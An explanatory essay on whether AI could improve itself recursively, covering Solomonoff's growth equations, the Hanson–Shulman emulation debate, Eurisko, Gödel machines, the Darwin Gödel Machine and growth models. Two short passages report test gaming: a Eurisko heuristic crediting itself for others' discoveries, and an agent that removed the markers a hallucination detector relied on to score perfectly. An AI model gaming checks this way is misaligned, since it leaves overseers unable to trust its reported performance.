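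Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was more optimistic. He thought that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific productivity by much more than n. His reason was that human scientists share ideas through speech, a very narrow channel, whereas the parts of one large machine could have complete access to each other. This argument applies only to a single large mind, because separate copies that talk to each other as people do would lose the advantage.

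Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, but in Solomonoff's equations the researchers don't think any faster. There are just more of them. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including machines with the ability of a human researcher, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would double the original community in a year at the starting price. Then

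dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, cheaper computing lets a given budget buy more researchers, who then lower the price of computing faster in the second. Solomonoff set A at about 0.17, so that a community of the original size would halve the price of computing every four years.

With any positive spending, c goes to infinity at a finite date. This takes about four and a half years if R is 1, eleven years if R is 0.1, and just over 21 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. The runaway requires both links. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate, and if the price stayed fixed, the community would add the same number of researchers every year. Each researcher's mind stays the same throughout.

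Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations no longer hold, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had become cheaper only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He admitted that one could only have faith, based on past performance, in technologies that nobody had yet discovered. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold during the eleven years.

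### Hanson and Shulman on emulated workers

An emulation is a working copy of a particular person's brain run on a computer. On 22 November 2008, Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman published rival accounts of what would happen once such copies became cheap. They agreed about most of the mechanism. Both expected emulations to do skilled work for less than human wages, owners to copy them as needed, and growth to speed up enormously.

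In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson imagines a project that has a working emulation too expensive to sell. Its engineers look for ways to cut corners, checking each time that the emulated person stays sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several factors of ten fairly easily, after which further gains would quickly become hard to find. Once an emulation cost well below the wages of some profession, the project would start selling copies. It could take months or years for regulators to approve the emulations and for customers to reorganise around them. Then the whole economy would settle into a faster growth rate, as he thought it had after the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

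*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman's reply, focuses on what happens inside the project. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can copy the engineers who built the emulation and have the copies improve it. The project is then limited by computing hardware instead of a shortage of skilled people. If a government handed over a large part of the nation's server farms, as it could, a project that had employed thousands would have millions of researchers working on the emulation software.

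Shulman put this into an equation. Let s be the number of researcher-years spent so far on the software, e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and h the amount of hardware. Then h × e researchers are at work, so

ds/dt = h × e,

where e rises as s does. With too little hardware, he said, self-improvement slows to a crawl, and with ten times more than steady growth requires, there is an immediate explosion.

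The equation doesn't quite support that contrast. If h is fixed, it works like the multiplier m for the speeded-up laboratory, so ten times the hardware gives the same curve in a tenth of the time. If the efficiency gains would run out after a million researcher-years, they run out at that point however many computers the project has. Hardware matters more when humans also do the research, as in Shulman's story. Suppose the project has 5,000 human engineers and enough hardware for 50 emulations. The emulations then do about 1% of the research, and doubling their efficiency hardly changes the total. With hardware for five million emulations, doubling their efficiency nearly doubles the total, so enough hardware can turn a negligible feedback loop into a dominant one.

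Hanson and Shulman disagreed mainly about how long these gains would last. Hanson thought the easy gains would be found first, as usual. Shulman accepted that returns would diminish, but thought that such a huge increase in researchers would overcome this for long enough to matter. Neither had any data on improving emulations, because no emulations existed. If Hanson was right, and a project found a thousandfold saving and then nothing more, it would end up with a thousand times as many workers on the same hardware, which would be an enormous one-off gain.

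They also disagreed about whether one project could keep its lead. Hanson expected information to leak between projects, and doubted that copies would stay loyal to one another: "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for months, and that copies of one carefully chosen person would start with exactly the same aims. He later argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Whether one project could keep its lead affects who would gain from a takeoff and how suddenly, but a feedback loop that ran through the whole world economy would be just as closed as one inside a single secret project.

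Yudkowsky commented under Hanson's post that emulations were people in silicon instead of carbon, so the scenario was "just more of the same but faster" and not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. He added that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would also know enough to make them smarter. Hanson answered that he was measuring efficiency relative to a first emulation, which would probably copy the brain in far more detail than necessary. On that view, much of the improvement would come from leaving out unnecessary detail, which reduces the computation a mind needs without making the mind any better. Chalmers similarly doubts that emulation is an extendible method, because beyond a certain point, copying brains more accurately doesn't make the copies more intelligent.

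Emulations might still build something more intelligent. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine a researcher who spent a hundred years studying AI in eight hours of ordinary time, then split into a million copies and ran at a thousand times human speed for a month. Together the copies would do more than 80 million years of work, and Shulman found it hard to believe that they would fail to build a superhuman AI. Hanson replied to his critics in general that his scenario assumed no other forms of machine intelligence. The two were therefore partly discussing different things, because Shulman was asking how long the economy of copied humans that Hanson described would last.

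### A single rise in ability

Better minds can do things that faster or more numerous ones can't. In Hall's view, chimpanzees could spend forever on the problem of AI without building anything as clever as themselves. If ability works this way, one permanent gain could let a mind solve problems that it couldn't have solved at any speed. Chalmers points out that small differences in ability between people already seem to have large effects on what they design. He describes the gap between Alan Turing and an average person as the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The comparison is unfair because Turing also had an education and colleagues that most people never had.

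If nothing the improved researchers discovered led to another gain, progress would continue from the higher level much as before.

Hall asked whether a speeded-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself in an exponential takeoff. There might be a threshold below which a mind can't keep improving itself indefinitely, however long it has. If so, a single enhancement that carried a mind over the threshold would start runaway self-improvement even if nobody repeated the enhancement, just as adding the last brick to a nuclear pile starts a chain reaction.

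The evidence for such a threshold at IQ 140 is weak. Hall chose the figure because he believed research scientists need about that score, and he acknowledged that the tests measure skills that only correlate with the ability to innovate. Many people already score that high, and none of them has achieved runaway self-improvement alone. Hall thought the best example of unlimited learning was the scientific community, and he concluded that a takeoff would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. So a mind that crossed the threshold might only become one more contributor to the feedback loop that science already had.

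### Does a static enhancement yield a singularity?

A one-off enhancement could make the future hard to predict, which is what Vinge meant by a "singularity". Solomonoff asked what it would be like to have a scientific community a hundred times as large. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and he asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year, when any one might take a person years to understand. A fixed number of human-level minds could make progress that quickly if there were enough of them, or if they ran fast enough, without any of them becoming smarter.

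An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop, and a static enhancement doesn't supply one just by being large. But the loop can run through something outside the enhanced mind. Uploaded chip engineers can design faster hardware for themselves to run on, and Solomonoff's machine researchers can lower the price of computing, so that the same money buys more of them. In both cases the design of the mind itself stays fixed.

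These loops increase the amount of thinking done in a year, but not its quality. If the original mind could not solve a problem however fast it ran or however many copies of it worked together, the problem stays unsolved until someone builds a mind that can solve it or redesigns an existing one so that it can.

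## Whether a system must understand its own design to improve it

Intelligence can apparently be produced without anyone understanding how it works. Evolution produced human intelligence without an understood design, and engineers now train AI models whose inner workings they can only partly explain. Some people nevertheless hold that no mind can build a greater one without an understood design for it, meaning an account of what each part does and why the parts together produce intelligence. If they are right, trial and error won't lead to an intelligence explosion, and people who enhance their brains without knowing why the enhancement works won't be able to build on it to enhance themselves again.

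### The case for an understood design

Igor Aleksander, an engineer who worked on artificial neural networks, came close to stating the claim in this form. According to Chalmers, he held that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology.

A more practical argument is that complicated systems break easily when changed. In the 2008 debate, a commenter compared an AI that modifies itself to someone performing brain surgery on himself, and predicted many more dead AIs than live ones. Yudkowsky replied that plenty of software lets people replace one module at a time, and that an AI with insight into its own algorithms would reason about its changes instead of trying them at random. But he conceded that an AI that started out badly written, and lacked the insight to make changes better than random, would gain much less from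 self-improvement and "probably stay inert".

Yudkowsky also explained why insight should matter so much. Another commenter had noticed that human chess players seem to improve in rough proportion to their practice, whereas chess programs need exponential gains in speed to make the same progress. Yudkowsky attributed this to people learning the regularities of the game while programs search through raw moves. He thought natural selection had a similar problem when an improvement needs several changes at once. If each of three changes turns up once in a thousand tries and is useless without the other two, a blind search will need about a billion tries to get all three together, but a designer who sees why they belong together can make them all at once.

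Understanding can save an enormous amount of searching. But that doesn't mean a system must understand its own design to improve it, because a blind search might still succeed if the system can make enough tries. Yudkowsky's inert AI has only bad ideas, and he didn't discuss what would happen if it could test a billion of them.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known argument that understanding will come slowly. In a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, they accepted that computers would keep getting faster, but argued that the software for a superhuman mind would first require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition. They did not expect that understanding to grow exponentially, because as scientists look deeper into a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe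 it. They called this the "complexity brake".

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain can't be as complicated as they implied, because the genome specifies it. He estimated that the genome holds only about 50 million bytes after compression, and that roughly half of those concern the brain. The rest of the brain's apparent complexity comes from repeating patterns many times and from learning.

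His figure limits the length of the recipe for a brain, but not the difficulty of understanding what the recipe makes. Very short computer programs can behave in ways nobody knows how to predict. His reply is therefore a weak answer to Allen and Greaves on neuroscience, but a stronger objection to their assumption that the science must come first. If a short recipe plus a lot of learning produces a mind, someone could find such a recipe and use it without understanding the result.

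### Minds that nobody understood

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding its design. Chalmers points out that evolution works without any prior intelligence or forethought, and he argues that humans, who have both, should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster. Evolution isn't a mind, so it doesn't directly refute the claim that a mind must understand its own design to build a greater one. But it removes the reason the claim was plausible, which was that greater intelligence seemed impossible without someone who understood the design.

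It's unclear how much evolution's success should encourage anyone planning a blind search. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom add that it may have been extraordinarily lucky, an objection Chalmers takes seriously. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone wondering about the odds would live on such a planet, so our existence is weak evidence about the odds. Octopuses are better evidence because they became fairly intelligent on a separate branch of the evolutionary tree. This suggests that luck doesn't explain the earlier stages, but it isn't evidence about the last step to human ability.

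AI models provide a more recent case. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers as productive as himself might write an adult-level mind by hand in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. Hall recounts that Turing thought it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind and then teach it. Modern language models are closer to this second plan. Engineers choose a network's structure, its training data and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the error. Nobody writes the methods that the trained network uses to prove a theorem or repair a program. Successive models have become much more capable, although researchers have not produced the complete theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves expected to come first.

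Engineers understand a good deal about training, so one could argue that a designer needs to understand the process that makes a mind rather than the mind itself. This is a fair amendment, but it gives up the original claim that a system must understand its own design, because a designer can understand the process without knowing what the parts of the finished mind do. Even the process is only partly understood, since engineers keep many training techniques because they worked in experiments, before anyone can explain why.

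### Extendible methods

Chalmers's notion of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, fits this kind of half-understanding. He argues that if people build human-level AI by an extendible method, they will soon be able to improve the method and build a more intelligent AI. Ordinary biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, since someone can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer without knowing how the resulting mind works.

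Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected that a series of gains can go on forever without getting far. Gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on never total more than 20. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as at least a fixed size. McDermott also doubted that any method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that his argument needs an extendible method only for the short step from human-level AI to something slightly better. More intelligent systems would then find new methods themselves, "hill-leaping" to distant designs that small improvements to the present one would never reach.

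A definition can't guarantee another step of that size, as Chalmers acknowledges. He has no conclusive argument for the proportionality thesis, the premise that more intelligent systems can design proportionately more intelligent successors. He was disappointed that none of his commentators examined it. So McDermott's objection fails against extendible methods but could still hold against the intelligence explosion.

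McDermott also made a more technical version of his argument, which Muehlhauser and Salamon answered in 2012. The argument concerns problems, such as some kinds of timetabling, where checking a proposed solution is easy but finding one seems to take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for them (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). McDermott argued that if the conjecture is true, there are no extendible methods. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that the conjecture is probably true, but pointed out that he had defined an extendible method as one whose products solve ever larger problems of this kind quickly and without exception. An intelligence explosion requires only that a program far outperform humans, who can't solve all these problems quickly either.

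A teacher in a Berkeley audience offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects that the parody fails because limits on the brain's capacity would bring diminishing returns. Extending a method works only while the thing it acts on can still change, and teaching doesn't change the design of the pupil's brain.

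### Universality and the bootstrap fallacy

Hall called a learning system universal if it is above the threshold for improving itself without limit. The name comes from the universal computer, which can run any program that other computers can. A system that can build its equal isn't necessarily universal. Humans might build an AI as clever as themselves, which could build another as clever as itself, without any of them being able to build something cleverer.

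Many AI researchers thought the idea of a self-improving AI was a mistake and called it the "bootstrap fallacy". Their evidence was half a century of learning programs that improved for a while and then stalled. The programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a narrow area, and the general ones "learned" only when someone reprogrammed them. There was also a theoretical argument that a learner fast enough to be useful can't be fully general. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some explanations over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, while a weak one makes it too slow for all but small problems.

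Hall replied that this experience came from brains and programs below the universal level, if there is one, and so couldn't show what happens above it. He also cited Solomonoff's theory of induction, which describes an ideal predictor that would find any regularity in its data. No computer can run it, but programs can approximate it more and more closely, and Hall took this to rule out any proof that learning must stop at a fixed level. His main evidence was the scientific community, which he concluded is already universal because its concepts have gone far beyond anything that human ancestors needed.

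The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Science hasn't hit a ceiling so far, but there may still be one. At best, science is an example of unlimited learning, which doesn't show that a system can redesign itself without limit.

The bootstrap-fallacy charge is weaker in one respect now that a single language model learns about many fields at once, but it remains more convincing on self-improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that most loops in which a model improves itself still level off quickly. One well-known method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, stops helping after a few rounds.

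Programs that rewrite themselves need some way to decide which changes to keep. Researchers have tried three main methods, which require very different amounts of understanding: learned rules of thumb, mathematical proof, and testing.

### Eurisko and learned rules of thumb

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some suggested new concepts and others rated how interesting a concept was. AM rediscovered the prime numbers, among other things, but eventually stopped finding much of interest. Lenat concluded that it needed new heuristics, so he let the heuristics in its successor, Eurisko, create or alter other heuristics as well as concepts. Eurisko picked a task, applied a heuristic, tried out the result, and rated its worth. It also raised the worth of heuristics that had led to good results, and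 so used them more.

This is a closed loop, and it worked for a time. In 1981 and 1982 Lenat won a national war-game tournament with fleets that he and Eurisko had designed. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory because he had weeded out Eurisko's bad results. Hall thinks it ironic that people cite AM and Eurisko as proof of the bootstrap fallacy, because the two programs came closest to the kind of learning everyone wanted.

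Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why the programs had stopped making progress. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics. A small random change to a short Lisp program often produces other meaningful mathematics. As AM moved away from its starting concepts, the definitions got longer, and random changes mostly produced nonsense. Heuristics are even harder to change this way, so Lenat gave Eurisko a special language in which small changes to a heuristic usually meant something. Eurisko could make progress until it exhausted what was easy to express in that language, and then a human had to design a better language.

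The rating of heuristics also went wrong. One heuristic rose to the top by finding valuable discoveries that it had not helped make and adding its own name to the list of those responsible.

Hall remarks that by the same reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, since more complicated organisms give it far more possible changes to search through. Because it didn't, he infers that the genetic code has some way of keeping small changes meaningful as complexity grows. If programmers could find and copy this property, a blind search might go much further than Eurisko's.

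### The Gödel machine and proof

In 2003 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would never have to guess whether a change was good. His Gödel machine works roughly like this:

1. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its environment, its goal and all of its own software, including the proof searcher.
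3. While the first program works, the second looks for a proof that switching to some particular new code now would achieve more of the goal than continuing to search.
4. If it finds such a proof, the machine replaces its code, possibly including the proof searcher, and carries on from there.

Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better change later, so a proof in step 3 also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. The machine doesn't need a second system to judge the first and a third to judge the second. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky accepted that this was genuine recursion, because the part that does the improving can also be improved, but he thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to realise.

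This proposal demands more understanding than any other, because the machine needs a complete and correct description of itself and a provable account of what each change will do. Most useful changes to a modern AI system come without such an account. An engineer might find that a new training method lowers the error rate by 2%, but nobody knows how to prove beforehand that it will. In the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) describes the approach as extremely difficult in practice for this reason. Chalmers had reservations because the implementation lagged so far behind the theory.

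A further problem arises if the successor also acts on proofs. Ideally, the machine would prove, before handing over control, that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, this amounts to proving that its own reasoning is reliable. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, shows that a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The machine therefore can't prove that all of its own proofs, or those of a successor with the same axioms, are reliable. It can do so for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

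The theorem still allows some changes. For example, the machine might prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, and such gains can add up. But the theorem blocks general trust in a successor at least as powerful as the machine itself, and an intelligence explosion consists of a long series of such successors. Humans face a version of this problem too. No scientist can prove that a cleverer colleague will always be right, so scientists rely on track records.

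### The Darwin Gödel Machine and testing

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with track records. Their Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a surrounding program, or harness, that gives it instructions and tools. It does so as follows:

1. Begin an archive with one simple agent.
2. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring so far.
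3. Have a language model read the record of the parent's failures and suggest a change. The parent then edits its own harness to make the change.
4. Test the resulting child on a set of programming tasks.
5. If the child can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.
6. Go back to step 2.

Keeping weaker agents matters because some of them lead to better ones. If an improvement needs two changes, the first may look worthless on its own, and a process that kept only the current best agent would discard an agent that had made only the first.

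After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks selected from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and had started to produce several solutions and pick the best.

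The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, however good its descendants became. This is almost exactly the intervention test. Progress levelled off sooner than in the full version, so the loop in the full version was closed, and the agents' gains helped produce further gains.

But the language model stayed frozen throughout, so the agent's understanding of programming did not change. By the definition of redesign used so far, most of the changes count as changes to tools. Humans had written the archive, the tests and the rules for choosing parents, and these also stayed fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds the same pattern across the field. Systems nearly always evolve one component in a sandbox, and nearly always test it on a fixed benchmark.

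Testing also made it possible to score well without doing the work, as Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic had. The team asked the agents to stop claiming they had run tools when they hadn't, and measured this with markers in the agents' output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

### Successors that can change the improver

Several systems from 2026 let the loop change some of the parts that had been fixed. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators change along with the agents. Its designers reasoned that a benchmark that separates good agents from bad ones at the start may be useless once all the agents are good. According to Zhang and colleagues, the system makes these changes within limited periods so that the scores stay steady enough to use for selecting agents.

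Escher-Loop goes further. Chen and colleagues describe it as a population of optimiser agents that improve both other agents and themselves, against a benchmark that keeps changing. The procedure that produces improvements can therefore be improved too, as in the Gödel machine, but without any proofs. Other researchers have applied automatic search to the algorithms that train language models. Those algorithms could shape the next model, so this search might lead to improvements in the language model itself, which the Darwin Gödel Machine left frozen.

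These designs show that researchers can build a program whose improving procedure changes. They don't show that the changes compound, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. Changing the evaluator also makes progress harder to measure. If an agent scores 80% on a test this month and 90% next month, after the system has rewritten the test, the agent may be better or the test may be easier. Chen and colleagues count at least five separate lines of work in 2026 that let evaluators improve along with the systems they judge. They don't think anyone yet knows whether this solves the problem or shifts it to judging the evaluators.

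### Does self-training need an outside signal?

A model that learns only from its own output has nothing to tell it which direction is better. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show this with a short calculation. Let Q be the distribution of outputs from the present model, and train a successor R to predict samples from Q. The successor's expected loss is

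H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q), the unpredictability of Q, doesn't depend on R, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q. The loss is smallest when D is zero, which happens when R equals Q. A perfect student of the old model is therefore a copy of it.

An imperfect student is worse off, at least in the simplest case, where each generation consists of N random samples from the last and nothing is added. Diversity then falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average. With a thousand samples, about 37% of the original diversity remains after a thousand generations, and eventually a single outcome takes over. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation shows how repeated copying can lose rare cases even when no single copy is bad.

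Zenil earlier argued that a loop must degenerate if the share of outside information in each round shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues still report the argument in that form, but Zenil and colleagues now consider it too strong. In their model, each round mixes a fraction α of the true distribution into the current one, which leaves 1 − α of the old error. If α is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the fraction of error left after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero even though α does too. If α falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error always remains. Whether the error disappears therefore depends on the total amount of correction over time.

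The signal doesn't have to come from people. A chess program can generate all of its own games because the rules determine who won. A proof checker can reject a bad proof without input from the program that wrote it, and a laboratory measurement can contradict an AI's hypothesis. Zenil and colleagues conclude that a self-improving system needs a process that proposes changes and a test that doesn't just reproduce the system's current judgments. A system could meet both conditions without human involvement.

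This has some experimental support. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe a study in which models from three companies criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of change between rounds fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. When a single verification step was added in the third round, they made progress again. Chen and colleagues also rank the available signals from most to least reliable, starting with formal proof checkers, then running the code, the opinions of trained judges, and the model's own confidence. Self-improvement has worked best with the more reliable signals, though the ranking describes a pattern in the papers, not a measured law.

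A reliable signal doesn't guarantee success. In another study in the survey, a model learned to write code from rewards that depended on whether the code worked. Its success rate rose and then collapsed, in some runs almost to zero, because the training process was unstable.

An outside signal also does not cover everything that matters. The computer scientist Zitong Yang told Schlak that verification was "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems". He added that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. Chen and colleagues consider choosing a question partly separate from verification, because a system can check its answers perfectly and still keep working on a problem that is no longer worth solving.

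They also report an encouraging case in which an autonomous system ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention. Partway through, it detected that its internal measure of progress was reaching record highs while its performance on the external target stayed the same. It then began to count high internal scores against a candidate. The system could correct its own measure of progress only because it had an external score to compare with.

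### Does it need a description of itself?

Zhang and colleagues think a system needs both an outside signal and the ability to refer to itself. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann, who noticed in the 1940s that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants at least as complex as themselves. He thought there was a critical level of complexity above which the process could "become explosive".

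His design for a machine above that level has three working parts and a blueprint of the whole machine. The constructor builds whatever a blueprint describes, the copier duplicates the blueprint, and a controller runs them in turn and attaches one copy of the blueprint to the new machine. Descendants can then inherit random changes to the blueprint.

Zhang and colleagues use simulation instead of construction. Their program simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates what happened, and outputs a modified version of the code. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs can exist. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if its first self-improving unit has this structure. They think current language models fall short of this and have only "quasi-introspection", partly because the models have incomplete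 access to their own workings.

The conjecture concerns a formal model of a self-contained program that can change every part of itself, and its authors say it doesn't guarantee any actual improvement. Many real loops aren't self-contained. An AI that trains a successor needs the training code and a way to test the result. It doesn't have to simulate its own thinking, because it can run a modified copy and see what happens.

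Von Neumann's machine also shows that a system can have a description of itself without understanding it. The copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, much as a cell copies its DNA. A self-improving system does seem to need a design it can copy and edit, either its own or its successor's. Software usually has one because it consists of files, but a living brain has no file that anyone can edit and run again.

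### Generating changes and recognising the good ones

If a system doesn't strictly need to understand its own design to improve it, it might still need some way to generate changes and some way to recognise the good ones. Evolution had mutation and survival, and the Darwin Gödel Machine has a language model and a set of programming tasks. This weaker claim fits the evidence much better than the claim that understanding is necessary, but it needs a few amendments, because Eurisko could both generate and evaluate changes and still stopped improving.

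One way understanding helps is by raising the share of changes that are good. If one change in a million helps and each test costs a cent, an improvement costs about $10,000. If understanding raises the share to one in a hundred, an improvement costs about $1. Cheaper testing can therefore make up for less understanding, and vice versa, up to a point. Eurisko failed because its share of good changes fell as its concepts grew, and nothing in the program could raise it again.

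The less a system understands its own design, the more accurate its test of proposed changes must be. Suppose a test passes every good change but also 1% of the bad ones. If one proposed change in ten is good, only about one in twelve of the accepted changes is bad. If one in a thousand is good, about ten of every eleven accepted changes are bad, and the system gets worse even as its scores rise. A system that required proofs, as Schmidhuber proposed, would never accept a bad change, but it would find very few changes to accept. The Darwin Gödel Machine could use ordinary tests because its language model had already learned a lot about programming and made many sensible suggestions. Its success is evidence that a system doesn't need to understand its design completely to improve it, but not that it can do so with no understanding at all.

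The test must also stay valid as the system improves, which is the hardest condition to meet for general intelligence. Tests of programming ability take few resources and are fairly reliable. Nobody has a comparable test for good judgement about which research to pursue, and a system that selects for programming scores may improve only at programming.

Someone judging a proposed enhancement should therefore ask how often such changes are likely to help, how long they take to test, and how often the test is wrong. The answers can differ enormously between kinds of minds. Testing a coding agent takes hours, so it hardly matters if most of its ideas fail. Testing a change to a child's brain could take twenty years, and most of the early ideas would probably fail too, since we know little about how genes shape the brain.

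## How to calculate whether a closed loop accelerates

Whether a closed loop speeds up depends on how much further improvement each gain yields, and how soon. Intel's design cycles, for example, formed a closed loop that didn't speed up.

Yudkowsky described closing a loop as changing the equation for progress from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y). In an open process, something outside makes the improvements at its own pace, so progress y depends only on time t. In a closed loop, the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. For example, if the open process progresses steadily, with F(t) = t, the closed version is dy/dt = y, which is exponential growth. He conceded that the closed version can be slower than the open one if the returns are weak enough.

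This is a rule of thumb, because F(t) is an amount of progress while dy/dt is a rate, and the same function may not fit both. It is safer to ask directly how the rate of progress depends on the level already reached.

### Five processes with the same start

Suppose five processes begin at y = 1. The first is open and gains 1 every year. The second is the same process after a one-off enhancement that doubles its speed. The other three are closed loops, whose speeds equal the square root of y, y itself and y squared. The solutions for the closed loops are (1 + t/2)², e^t and 1/(1 − t) respectively, where t is in years.

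| Process | Equation | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 4 years | Years taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | dy/dt = 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1, 2, 4 |
| One-off doubling of speed | dy/dt = 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| Weak loop | dy/dt = √y | 2.25 | 6.25 | 9 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| Proportional loop | dy/dt = y | 2.7 | 20 | 55 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| Strong loop | dy/dt = y² | infinite | – | – | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

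The weak loop takes four years to catch up with the one-off doubling. Even the strong loop, which reaches infinity after one year, is behind it for the first six months. After five months, the one-off doubling would be ahead of the other four processes, so early results are a poor guide to which process will run away.

"Accelerate" can mean that a loop's speed rises or that its growth rate rises. The weak loop accelerates only in the first sense. Its speed rises from 1 unit a year to 2.5 after three years, but its growth rate falls from 100% a year to 40%, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. From here on, "accelerate" means that the growth rate rises, which is what economists who study these loops usually mean. Only the strong loop accelerates in this sense.

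A simple example also illustrates Yudkowsky's concession. Suppose that ability y makes the improver y times as productive, but each further step becomes y² times as hard. Then dy/dt = y/y² = 1/y, and y reaches only 2.65 after three years, compared with 4 for the open process. If the improver stayed at its original productivity, which would cut the loop, y would reach only 2.15. The loop helps, but ability still grows more slowly than in an open process whose problems don't get harder.

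### When ideas get harder to find

Research usually gets harder, so a calculation has to weigh the growing difficulty against the growing ability. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrated this with a toy model in their March 2025 report for Forethought. In the model, an AI researcher writes one paper a month, using a fixed stock of computers. After two papers, the AI's software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers.

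If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the next two doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases. Since the number of researchers doubles each time, progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two.

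The economist Charles Jones introduced a more general equation in 1995. Leaving out constants, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

Here A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 because duplicated work and poor coordination usually keep twice as many researchers from making twice as much progress.

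With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), which falls as A rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × A^λ = A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

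(dA/dt)/A = A^(λ−β)

The proportional growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. This condition is usually written in terms of the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the toy model, where λ is 1, r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

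A fizzle can still bring a lot of progress. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still becomes about 30 times as capable in less than a year. If r were 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and so on.

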